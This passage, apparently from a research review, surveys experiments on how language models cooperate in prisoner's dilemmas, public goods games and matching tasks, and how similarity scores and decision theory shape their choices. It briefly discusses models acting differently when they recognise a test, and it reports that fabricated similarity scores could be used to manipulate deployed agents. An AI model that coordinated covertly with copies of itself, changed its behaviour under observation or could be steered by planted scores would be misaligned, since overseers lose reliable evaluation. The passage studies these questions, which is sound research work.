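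The final round is the closest here to a one-shot game because neither player can respond to it, although both remember the previous nine rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in none of the last. Gemini seems to have cooperated for the sake of later rounds, while Claude either had an additional motive or didn't apply the argument for defecting at the end.

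Cooperation rates moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57%. If models were cooperating because they had become capable enough to find the argument from similarity, one would expect similar trends at both developers. The two developers' models scored about the same in games of coordination and strategic depth, so a difference in understanding games is unlikely to explain the gap in cooperation. Differences in how the companies train their models are a more likely explanation.

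### How much the prompt matters

Putting these experiments side by side shows how little a single rate says about a model.

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 50% in one round, with neutral labels and an instruction to maximise points (Tewolde and colleagues) | 95% in one round, with a choice to give or keep (Li and Shirado) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% over ten rounds, with neutral labels (the 25-model comparison) | 96% in one round, with a choice to give or keep (Li and Shirado) |
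| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Near 0% in one round, with neutral labels and an instruction to maximise points (Tewolde and colleagues) | About 70% over ten rounds, with neutral labels (the 25-model comparison) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% after cooperation and 22% after defection, over ten rounds (the 25-model comparison) | Almost 100% with a 99% chance of another round and some history visible (Liu and colleagues) |

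Repetition could explain the difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated far less in the repeated game even though there was more to gain from cooperating. Something in the wording, the labels or the payoffs must have outweighed that incentive.

To find out what, an experimenter has to change one feature at a time. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) changed the size of the payoffs by multiplying them all by the same number, between 0.01 and 1,000. This makes no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. The game was again a repeated one, with two copies of a model playing ten rounds. The story was a criminal interrogation, and each player had to keep its total penalty low.

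All five models' cooperation rates changed with the scale. Grok 4.20's varied most, from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. The largest changes came at small fractions, and going from ordinary to very large numbers had no consistent effect. This is compatible with Kundu and colleagues' finding that multiplying by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points and hid most of the effect.

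Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. Part of this difference may come from inconsistent translation, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward.

In the same study, each player received a one-line persona. At every level of stakes tested, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The difference for Qwen3 was 91 percentage points at the smallest stakes.

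Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but one possibility is that the models mistake penalties for points. Each player's penalty is 6 if both choose Option A and 2 if both choose Option B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore the selfish choice. If the numbers were points, Option B would score higher whatever the other player did, but both players would score higher if both chose A than if both chose B. A selfish player making this mistake would therefore choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative player would choose A. Asking the models which outcome they preferred would be an easy way to check.

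The evidence on stories, labels and goals is weaker, because these experiments mostly held such features constant or changed several at once. The 25-model comparison assigned neutral letters at random, which prevents a preference for one letter from distorting the average but doesn't show how a word like "give" would affect models' choices. Its author planned to vary the stories, goals and personalities but did not do so at scale. The obvious next experiment would test four prompts in a single one-shot game, combining either neutral labels or "give" with either an instruction to maximise points or no goal. Running each prompt 100 times would show whether the label or the goal accounts for most of GPT-4o's change.

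### Memorised games and recognised tests

Tewolde and colleagues suspect their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because training texts discuss it often. They left out the game's name to discourage memorised answers, but the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 are still easy to recognise.

The researchers also tested models on the traveller's dilemma and this form of the trust game, which they say no one had previously tried with AI agents. Average payoffs in these two games were 6% and 9% of the way from general defection to full cooperation, close to the 10% in the prisoner's dilemma. Recent models therefore don't need to have memorised an answer to the prisoner's dilemma to defect, though they may have learned the general method of looking for dominated options.

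Memorisation more plausibly explains the cooperation that Liu and colleagues observed. With no visible history and no written reasoning, all seven of their models cooperated in at least 87% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. In the trust game, none exceeded 10%. A general disposition to cooperate should have appeared in both. Writing about the prisoner's dilemma commonly links "repeated prisoner's dilemma" with "cooperate", and models that had learned this association would show this split, although the games also differ in their payoffs and the players' roles.

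Recognising that it is being tested could also affect a model's choice, separately from recognising the game. A model that thinks researchers are watching might cooperate because its training rewarded considerate behaviour, or defect because it takes the exercise to be a game theory question with a correct answer. Li and Shirado's prompt began by telling the models that they were participating in a study, and CoopEval's description of a decision-making game makes the test almost as obvious. Neither experiment included a disguised version for comparison, so the effect on their cooperation rates is unknown.

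A disguised version of the game could present the same payoffs as an ordinary task, such as two purchasing agents deciding whether to share information about suppliers. The disguise would add a new cue to the prompt, so the experimenter would need to use several such tasks and look for a difference that appears in all of them.

### What an uninformed model has reason to do

In both of these one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, EDT's threshold is one half, as in the standard game. If a model assumes that the co-player is either a copy that will choose exactly as it does or a player that chooses independently, it should cooperate only if it thinks a copy is more likely than not. The prompts give it no reason to think so. Li and Shirado called the partner "another participant", which sounds like a person. In CoopEval, even a model that knew the list of players and thought each equally likely would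 have put the chance of facing its own copy at only one in six.

CoopEval's stag hunt results also suggest that models don't assume by default that the other player will choose as they do. In this game, both players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly, and hunting a hare is safe. A player confident that the other would make the same choice would hunt the stag, even if she cared only about her own payoff. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often didn't hunt the stag.

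Acausal coordination is one of the less likely explanations for GPT-4o cooperating in 95% of games with an unknown partner. A habit of giving would explain this result without any unusual belief about the partner, and it would also explain the equal split in the dictator game. Such cooperation rates change with the developer, the model generation and the wording, which also suggests that acausal coordination is not the cause.

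A rate near zero is equally uninformative about whether a model can coordinate acausally. Followers of EDT and of causal decision theory (CDT) should both defect against a stranger, so the newer models' behaviour fits either theory. But their low baseline makes them better subjects for later experiments. If a model that defects against an unknown player starts to cooperate when it learns that the player is similar, the reason cannot be an unconditional habit of cooperating. A model that already cooperates in 95% of games has little room to show an increase.

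## Experiments that tell models how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on nine models, eight of which almost always defected when the prompt did not mention similarity.

### Cooperation at each similarity score

The game and the basic prompt were the same as in CoopEval, including the instruction to maximise one's own points. The prompt then gave a percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own.

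The final version explained that the score described how similarly the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". It added that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points, so that models would not take the score as an instruction to coordinate. It also said that the other agent had the same information. This matters to an evidential reasoner because a co-player who had not seen the score would face a different problem, so the model's choice would be weaker evidence of the co-player's.

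Each model reasoned briefly in writing and gave ten answers at every score.

| Models | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
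| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Ten answers per score give only a rough cooperation rate, since a model that defects a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. But chance cannot explain why all six models went from no cooperation to full cooperation as the score rose.

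Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) should defect at every similarity score, even 100%. GPT 5.4 mini did so, though a fixed habit of picking the dominant option would produce the same result. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither CDT nor evidential decision theory, because an evidential reasoner who cooperates at 80% has even more reason to cooperate at 100%. In one answer at 100%, Claude argued that an identical player would also see that defecting dominates, so both would defect. Claude used the similarity to predict that the players would agree, but didn't consider what its own choice would indicate about the other player's.

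Written reasoning usually made models cooperate less with unknown co-players, but it had a different effect here, at least on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tested Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort, and it responded to the score similarly at all four, including the lowest, where it wrote no reasoning. Its switch from defecting to cooperating was most gradual at low effort and sharpest at high effort, where it defected below a score of 50% and cooperated above it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends this if the score is the chance that the co-player follows the model's choice. More reasoning brought Gemini closer to EDT's recommendation, whereas it should have moved a causal reasoner towards defecting at every score.

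### Larger benefits and the position of the switch

In the standard game, the threshold is 50% if the score is the chance that the co-player follows and 75% if it is the chance that the two choices match. A model that starts to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80% could be using either rule.

Kundu and colleagues then raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 and to 10, leaving its cost at 1. On the first reading of the score, the thresholds fall to 20% and 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10–30%. Claude Haiku cooperated more at low scores than before, but its cooperation still fell at very high scores, and GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting.

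The researchers compared these results only with the first reading. Applying the earlier matching rule to the same payoffs gives thresholds of 60% and 55%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched at far lower scores, so they can't have been purely self-interested reasoners who took the score as the chance of a match. (One caption implies that the larger benefit was 9 instead of 10, which would make the thresholds for that benefit 11% under the first reading and 56% under the matching rule.)

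This is much better evidence than a rise in cooperation alone. We wouldn't expect a model that had only learned to associate "similar" with "cooperate" to cooperate at lower similarity when the benefit was larger. These three models seem to have combined the score with the payoffs, roughly as EDT recommends.

The remaining alternative explanation is that a model cares about others in proportion to how similar they are, so that a score of 20% makes each of the co-player's points worth a fifth of its own. The choices alone do not rule this out, because such a model would follow a rule of the same form as the evidential reasoner's and cooperate at the same scores. The instruction to maximise its own points counts against this explanation, as does the written reasoning, in which models rarely appealed to the players' combined welfare. Raising only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator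 could separate the two explanations, as in the earlier example, but every numerical version in the experiment kept a fixed cost and a fixed benefit.

The researchers also tried a version without numbers, in which the prompt only ranked the four outcomes for each player. A ranking doesn't determine a threshold, because it leaves open how much better one outcome is than the next. Models cooperated less around the switch, but they still switched at similar scores because, according to their written reasoning, they had filled in the missing numbers themselves. They usually used the payoffs of the standard game or a rescaled version of them. So the models recognised the prisoner's dilemma even without its payoffs, and some of their response to the score may also come from texts about that game.

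### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues generalize the pattern into a theory of how models treat similarity. Suppose all players use the same strategy, and one of them considers switching to a different one. She expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity between them, and otherwise to keep the old strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise her expected payoff.

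If *b* is 0, nobody follows a player who switches strategy, and the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. If *b* is 1, everyone switches together, so a strategy can be an equilibrium only if it is the best one for all players to use. In the standard game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection when *b* is below one half and mutual cooperation when it is above.

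In other games, the researchers prove a limit on how much players can lose by being less than perfect copies. In a two-player game, a player in a similarity equilibrium gets at most *R*(1 − *b*) less than she would if both used the best common strategy, where *R* is the gap between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *n* players, *b* is replaced by its (*n* − 1)th power, so the limit rises quickly as the group grows. At a similarity of *b* = 0.9, the limit is 10% of *R* for two players and 19% for three.

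Some games have no similarity equilibrium at certain values of *b*. The traveller's dilemma, in which two players name numbers from 2 to 5 and the lower one earns a bonus, has none when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5. Take *b* = 0.45, and suppose both players name 5. A player who switches to 4 gets 6 if the other stays and 4 if the other follows, an average of 5.1, which is better than 5. Undercutting also raises her average when both name 4 or both name 3. But when both name 2, switching to 5 gets her 0 if the other stays and 5 if the other follows, an average of 2.25, which is better than 2, so a player who reasons this way would never settle on a number.

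The theory describes behaviour, and Kundu and colleagues do not present it as an account of what a rational agent should do. A follower of CDT would reject it for the same reason she rejects EDT. It also differs from Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which determines the dependence between the players' choices as part of the solution, whereas a similarity equilibrium takes *b* as an input. Fixing *b* in advance assumes an answer to the question of how a model's knowledge of its own policy changes the correlation, instead of addressing it.

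Results from other games fit the theory less well. In the three-player public goods game from CoopEval, a player who contributes loses half a point and gains back half a point for each other player who follows her. Her expected gain is therefore *b* − 0.5, which gives the same 50% threshold as the standard game. Gemini cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time. Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

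Kundu and colleagues suggest that a score of 50% looks less attractive with two co-players because both will follow only a quarter of the time. The chance that both follow is irrelevant in this game because each contribution adds to the payoff separately, and their own theory gives a threshold of 50%. It would be a good reason to hold back if contributions were useless unless everyone made one. DeepSeek and Gemma either miscalculated or had learned something about similarity that applies mainly to the two-player prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek also mostly defected in the traveller's dilemma at a score of 100%, where the evidential case for naming 5 is simplest.

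The researchers' fourth game was Chicken, a version of hawk–dove in which two drivers can yield or go straight, and both lose 10 points if neither yields. The theory predicts that drivers will yield 90% of the time at zero similarity and that this rate will rise gradually to 100% between copies. Most models yielded about 90% of the time when the prompt gave no similarity score, and nearly any score made them yield more often, usually every time. Daley and Sadowski's theory also predicts more yielding in such games, but neither theory predicts a jump at low scores.

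Unlike the other models, Gemini yielded only 70% of the time at a score of 0%, and Gemma never yielded. Both reasoned that a completely different player would not choose the same action. This treats 0% as a guarantee of opposite choices, which is the matching interpretation. But their choices in the prisoner's dilemmas with larger benefits had ruled out that interpretation, so they apparently interpreted the score differently in different games.

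### Correlated strangers and named copies

In a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, Za and colleagues varied the co-player's identity separately from the correlation between the players' decisions. The prompt told the model whether the co-player would reach the same conclusion as it did, a simpler design than giving a graded similarity score. Models cooperated as much with a stranger who would reach the same conclusion as with a copy who would. Za and colleagues conclude that apparent self-recognition in these games is actually an inference about correlation.

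This weakens the rival explanation that the payoff experiments did not rule out, though a model that valued anyone who thinks as it does could still produce the same result. The equal cooperation rates are also weaker evidence if both were close to 100%, because a mild preference for copies would then be hard to detect.

Telling a model that its co-player will reach the same conclusion supplies much of the reasoning the model would otherwise have to do. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible, and the model needs no arithmetic to see which is better. Such a prompt tests whether a model accepts the evidential argument under the conditions most favourable to it, but can't show whether the model would work out by itself that a copy is likely to choose as it does.

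Za and colleagues also found that an instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. This is less surprising given that CDT and EDT disagree about what is rational against a correlated player. An experimenter who adds "rational" to a prompt to reduce noise may therefore be choosing a decision theory for the model. In another part of the study, the researchers used five to ten sample scenarios to predict how a model would behave in new ones. Their method explained 51% of the variation on average and 70% at best, so much of what a model does in a given game can't yet be predicted from its choices in a few others.

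In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) described the opponent to each model either as another AI agent or by the model's own name, instead of making a statement about correlation. For example, they told GPT-4o that it would play with either another AI agent or GPT-4o. The models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put in a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. The prompts also told each player to prioritise collective welfare, its own payoff, or neither.

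In the first two studies, models told they were playing against themselves were actually playing a different model. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, with 100 games per condition. The first study repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for reasoning. The second reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the model's own name as the opponent's, in games where both players had the same instruction.

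| Model | First study, collective | First study, selfish | Second study, collective | Second study, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

The selfish column of the first study looks like evidential reasoning. In a single round, a player who contributes a point loses 0.2 and gives the other 0.8, so a selfish evidential reasoner should contribute if she thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one in four. But the collective column shows the opposite pattern, and evidential reasoning gives a player who wants the best for both no reason to contribute less to a copy. In the second study, most of the effect disappeared and two of the four selfish models changed direction. Long and Teplica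 describe the differences there as slightly less pronounced, which understates the change in these averages.

A model may also fail to recognise its own name. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred from the name "Claude Sonnet 4" in the prompt that it was facing another AI instead of a human. In another, it complained about being reminded for the seventh time of the rules and its opponent's name, and interpreted the repetition as emphasising competition. For a model that doesn't recognise its own name, the experiment compared a named opponent with an unnamed one.

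The third study used real copies, four at a time, with 50 games per condition. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it saw its own name, the opposite of its behaviour in the first study. Qwen3 with the selfish instruction also contributed up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 with the selfish instruction contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. With four players and the same multiplier, a selfish evidential reasoner would need a probability above one half to contribute, so a weaker effect than in the first study would not be surprising, but a reversal is harder to explain.

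The game's 20 rounds also give a selfish player an ordinary reason to contribute early, since the opponent can respond later. In the first study, every model except Llama 4 already changed its contribution by 2 to 3 points, up or down, in the opening round. The models had no history to react to at that point, but they all knew that 19 rounds would follow. These results are best treated as the effect of a prompt cue, where a model's own name changes its contributions in a direction that depends on the other instructions.

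### The same information in different words

Kundu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of wording by restating their similarity scores as difference scores. They described a "70% similar" co-player as "30% different" or "30% dissimilar". The information was the same, so an evidential reasoner that understood the prompt should not have changed its choice.

Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma stopped cooperating at every score except 0% different, and Claude Haiku defected throughout. Whether the score was worded as "similar" or "different" affected Gemma as much as the number did, although its response to larger benefits had been among the clearest signs of evidential reasoning. A charitable explanation is that a 30% difference in how two agents reason may seem large enough to change a conclusion. Even then, Gemma's estimate of the correlation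 would depend on the experimenter's choice of adjective.

Another prompt told models that someone had computed a similarity score between 0 and 1 but that it was not available for display. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated anyway. They may have been responding to the mere mention of similarity, but evidential reasoning could also lead to cooperation here. In the standard game, an evidential reasoner's expected gain from cooperating is 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the chance that the co-player follows, so only the average of the possible scores matters. If a model considers all scores equally likely, that average is one half and the model should be indifferent. Even a slight suspicion that the hidden score is high would be enough for it to prefer cooperating.

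But the prompt gave it no grounds for that suspicion. The prompt also didn't explain that similarity referred to reasoning and conclusions, so these three models based their cooperation on similarity without being told how similar the other player was or what "similar" meant.

### Scores from irrelevant tests and coin tosses

In the experiments so far, the prompt gave the score without explaining where it came from. Kundu and colleagues next told models that the score reflected how alike the two agents' answers were on a test they had supposedly taken beforehand. The seven published tests ranged from Newcomb-like decision problems and moral dilemmas to a questionnaire about career interests, with items such as how much one would like to drive a bus.

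Two agents who agree about Newcomb's problem are quite likely to agree about the prisoner's dilemma, whereas agreement about driving buses is much weaker evidence that they will. The prompt described the test, gave sample questions and urged the model to think hard about how much the test mattered to the decision. Models still treated all seven tests much alike, though cooperation began at slightly lower scores for a few, including the Newcomb-like problems. Claude Haiku, whose cooperation had previously fallen sharply at high scores, now cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% and above, whatever the test.

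The researchers then used scores that could not contain any information about the agents. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, ignoring anything the agent itself produced, and the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

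Gemini's and Claude's responses look like the effect of a cue, but the prompts make that conclusion less certain. After describing the coin tosses, they still described the other agent's decision-making and reasoning as X% similar to the model's. A model that gave that claim more weight than the coin-toss description had an evidential reason to cooperate. The 100% score is also a problem, because two sequences of 100 fair tosses have a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching completely, so a careful reader might doubt that the tosses were random. A better prompt would report the matching tosses without any claim about decision-making.

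Even so, a model that notices the contradiction should hesitate, as DeepSeek and Gemma usually did. Gemini applied the score very precisely in the payoff experiments but was among the least careful about where the score came from. Responding correctly to a stated correlation and checking whether it exists appear to be separate skills.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* explains why the second skill matters to people who deploy models. In its setting, two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives only a number for how different the two policies are. If that number is the same whatever they submit, the equilibria are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both policies then defect, because neither person loses anything by submitting a policy that defects.

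If the signal depends on the policies in a suitable way, it can support any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the other player could hold them to. Two signal values are enough. Suppose the signal is 0 when both players have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and the agreed policies defect when it is 1. A player who submits a different policy then loses the other's cooperation. The supported outcomes can be lopsided, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two thirds of the time. But under some natural conditions on how the signal measures difference, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

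The distribution of the noise limits how much cooperation such a signal can produce. The threshold policies in the earlier example could always cooperate because the noise was spread evenly over an interval. If the noise is bell-shaped, the threshold in an equilibrium of the standard game cannot be above the most common noise value, so identical policies cooperate at most half the time.

The people who submit these policies have a causal reason to choose cooperative ones. A language model reading a score in a prompt has no such reason, because its choice comes after the score and can't alter it. A model that cooperates whenever its prompt describes the other player as similar is easy to exploit, and Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

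### Similarity measured from behaviour

The similarity scores in these experiments were invented. To test the effect of real scores, the researchers gave Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma 150 questions from each of four tests and computed similarity in two ways. The first was how often two models gave the same answer. For the second, a model read another model's answers and reasoning and rated how similar that model's decision-making was to its own. The rating model was not shown its own answers or told what the rating was for.

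Almost all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models often gave different answers. They then played the prisoner's dilemma with the real scores in their prompts. As in CoopEval, the average payoffs translate directly into cooperation rates:

| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own ratings |
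|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questionnaire | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

The last row is the most informative. The same five models had taken the same test, but they almost never cooperated when given one score and cooperated most of the time when given the other. The real connection between their choices in the prisoner's dilemma cannot have depended on who calculated the score.

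When models rated each other's similarity using only the reasoning on the personality questionnaire, cooperation rose to 80%, the highest rate in the experiment. If GPT 5.4 mini always defected, as it did at every score in the first experiment, 80% is the most the five models could have reached when weighted equally. The other four would have had to cooperate in every game, including those against GPT 5.4 mini, which would have benefited without cooperating in return. They had judged it similar to themselves from its reasoning about personality questions, but its choice in the prisoner's dilemma would have had no connection with theirs.

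### Similarity inferred from past play

A model could also work out the similarity itself from the other player's past behavior. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are built on large general-purpose models and plan ahead in simple social dilemmas. The agents reached stable cooperation where standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

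The researchers explain this with their theory of "embedded Bayesian agents". A standard agent treats its own decision as separate from the world it predicts, while an embedded agent also predicts its own future actions and is uncertain about the algorithm that produces them. If past behaviour suggests that an embedded agent's partner makes decisions the same way it does, then the agent's leaning towards cooperation during planning is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. The earlier example of a model that does not know whether its cooperation rate is 95% or 5% has the same structure.

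From this, Meulemans and colleagues derive the embedded equilibrium, which they propose as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's plan is best according to its own beliefs, which may link the partner's choice to the action the agent is considering. Unlike Kundu and colleagues' theory, this one doesn't require an external similarity score, because the link comes from the agent's beliefs about itself and its partner.

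Past play can create such a link. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner always decides as it does, and otherwise takes the partner to be independent. It then sees that the two agreed on five decisions. If an independent player would have agreed half the time, five agreements are 32 times as likely from a partner who always decides as the agent does, and the probability that the partner is of this kind rises to 89%. In the standard game, that is more than enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. But if the decisions were so easy that an independent player would have agreed 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 30%, and EDT recommends defecting. Agreement is good evidence of similarity only when an independent player could easily have disagreed, and most models in the coin-toss experiment failed to take this into account.

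The agents in these experiments see a record of earlier play before they decide, so the tests are not anonymous one-shot games. According to Kundu and colleagues, the record showed either the two agents' previous games with each other or games that each had played separately against the same set of fixed characters. With the first kind of record, an agent may cooperate to return a favour or because its partner has proved reliable. With the second kind, the agents have no favours to return because they have never played each other, but the record still shows how often the partner cooperates. An agent that dislikes exploiting cooperators could respond to that without inferring anything about similarity.

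Researchers could distinguish a response to generosity from an inference of similarity by choosing the records carefully. Suppose a model has cooperated with five of ten fixed characters. One stranger cooperated with the same five, and another cooperated with the other five. Both strangers look equally generous, so a model that responds to generosity should treat them alike. A model that infers similarity should cooperate only with the first, provided this much agreement convinces it that the two of them will also choose alike in the new game.

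## Matching tasks that separate baseline similarity from coordination

Two players choosing between two options will often agree by chance. They are much less likely to do so on an open question such as "name any city", so it is a better test of how alike they are. Economists have long used such questions to find out whether people give the same answer because they think alike or because they are trying to match.

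Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply answered questions with people who were rewarded for giving the same answer as someone else. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, reports that when asked to write down any day of the year, 6% of the first group chose December 25, compared with 44% of the second group. Two people drawn from the first group would both name that day about 0.4% of the time, and two from the second about 19%.

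Mehta and her co-authors distinguish three kinds of salience. An answer has primary salience for a person if it stands out to her, and secondary salience if she believes it stands out to others. It has Schelling salience, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, if it seems obvious to people trying to coordinate. Someone asked for a positive number might think of 7 and expect others to do the same. If she were trying to match a stranger, she might name 1 instead, because it is the first number.

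### Sixteen models and 301 people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used this design with language models and added a condition that rewarded players for giving different answers. Their 12 questions asked for things like a city, a disease, a flower or a positive number. Each of 301 people in the United States took part in one condition and could earn a $1 bonus. In November 2025, the researchers asked each of 16 models every question 50 times per condition, in separate runs, for a total of 28,800 answers. The models' prompts mentioned an unspecified reward.

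The measure is the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers to the same question are the same. If *N* runs of a model give valid answers and *m* of them give a particular answer, the agreement rate between copies is the sum, over all the different answers, of

(*m* / *N*) × (*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1).

The subtractions prevent a run from being paired with itself. If the answer is Paris in 30 of 50 runs and Tokyo in the other 20, the rate is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (50 × 49), or 51%. The rate for two different models is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share of runs in one model times its share in the other.

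| Who is paired | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

### Subtracting the baseline

Copies rewarded for matching agreed 72% of the time, compared with 58% without any incentive, so the incentive raised agreement by only 14 points. Someone who saw only the 72% could easily credit the models with far too much coordination.

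People gained 17 points, but from a much lower baseline. The models closed more of the gap to perfect agreement, a third compared with a fifth for people.

The 14-point figure is probably too low, because both rewarded conditions told the models to think thoroughly, while the condition without an incentive did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the baseline for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The same models had agreed about 73% of the time when rewarded for matching, so the estimated effect of the incentive doubles to about 28 points. Even then, the baseline accounts for more than half of the agreement in the rewarded condition.

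Some models also departed from the averages. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies 89% of the time without an incentive but 79% when rewarded for matching. It wrote no reasoning without the incentive and about 4,000 sentences over 600 runs with it, so the reasoning may have led different runs to different answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also agreed slightly less when rewarded for matching. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92% or 93% of the time in every condition, including the one that rewarded it for differing.

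The answers about positive numbers are the clearest sign that models were trying to match. Without an incentive, 37% of all the models' answers were 7 and 5.8% were 1. With a reward for matching, 7 fell to 14% and 1 rose to 78.8%. If the reward had only made models more consistent in giving their usual answer, 7 should have become more common. Instead, most answers were 1, which is easier for two players to settle on. The chance that two answers drawn from the whole pool matched rose from about 26% to 65%.

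### What models do when told they face a copy

The prompts in the main experiment described the other player as "another LLM". In a variation, they described it as a person using an identical copy of the model. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the reward was for matching and fell by 2.0 points when it was for differing. Both changes were statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

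The models' written reasoning changed much more than their choices. When trying to match a copy, they wrote less about what would come to the other player's mind and more about which answer was uniquely obvious. When trying to differ from a copy, they wrote more about choosing at random.

This information unsurprisingly made little difference to matching, since Paris is a good guess whether or not the other player is a copy. It should matter more when the aim is to give different answers. If a model picks an obscure city to avoid the other player's choice, its copy will probably pick the same city for the same reason. Two copies with the same prompt will never differ if they always give their single best answer, so they need to randomise.

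To check whether the models could do this, Ballestero and colleagues had each model list 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and then pick one at random from its list. Copies agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were merely rewarded for differing. So the models could have done much better, but even telling them about the copy hardly reduced how often they agreed. They often seem not to have acted on the thought that a copy reasons as they do when they made their final choice.

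### Why matching does not require acausal coordination

A model can match another player by ordinary strategic reasoning. Suppose it believes the other player will name Paris with 60% probability and Tokyo with 30%. It should then name Paris, which wins 60% of the time. It can treat the other player's choice as fixed and independent of its own, so both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend Paris.

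In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in matching tasks, no belief about an independent co-player gives cooperation a higher expected payoff than defection. A model could therefore be excellent at matching and, without inconsistency, never cooperate in a one-shot dilemma.

Other accounts of matching lead to the same conclusion. Standard game theory cannot easily justify naming a salient answer, because any answer is a good choice if the other player gives it too. *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games* (Colman, 1997) explains the choice by the Stackelberg heuristic, in which a player chooses as though the other player will foresee her choice and make the best response to it. In a matching game, this leads her to the option that is best for both. The heuristic resembles evidential reasoning but gives the opposite answer in the standard game. The best response to cooperation is defection,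 so she would expect −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. A player can therefore treat the other's choice as depending on her own, match well, and still defect.

### A forum dispute about shared answers

The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a smaller experiment with five reasoning models and 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe". Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The five scored 644 points in total. Each match gives both models a point, so different models matched 322 times out of a possible 750, or 43%. All five answered "pond" to "A minor lake", but Grok 4 answered "Grok" to "An AI model".

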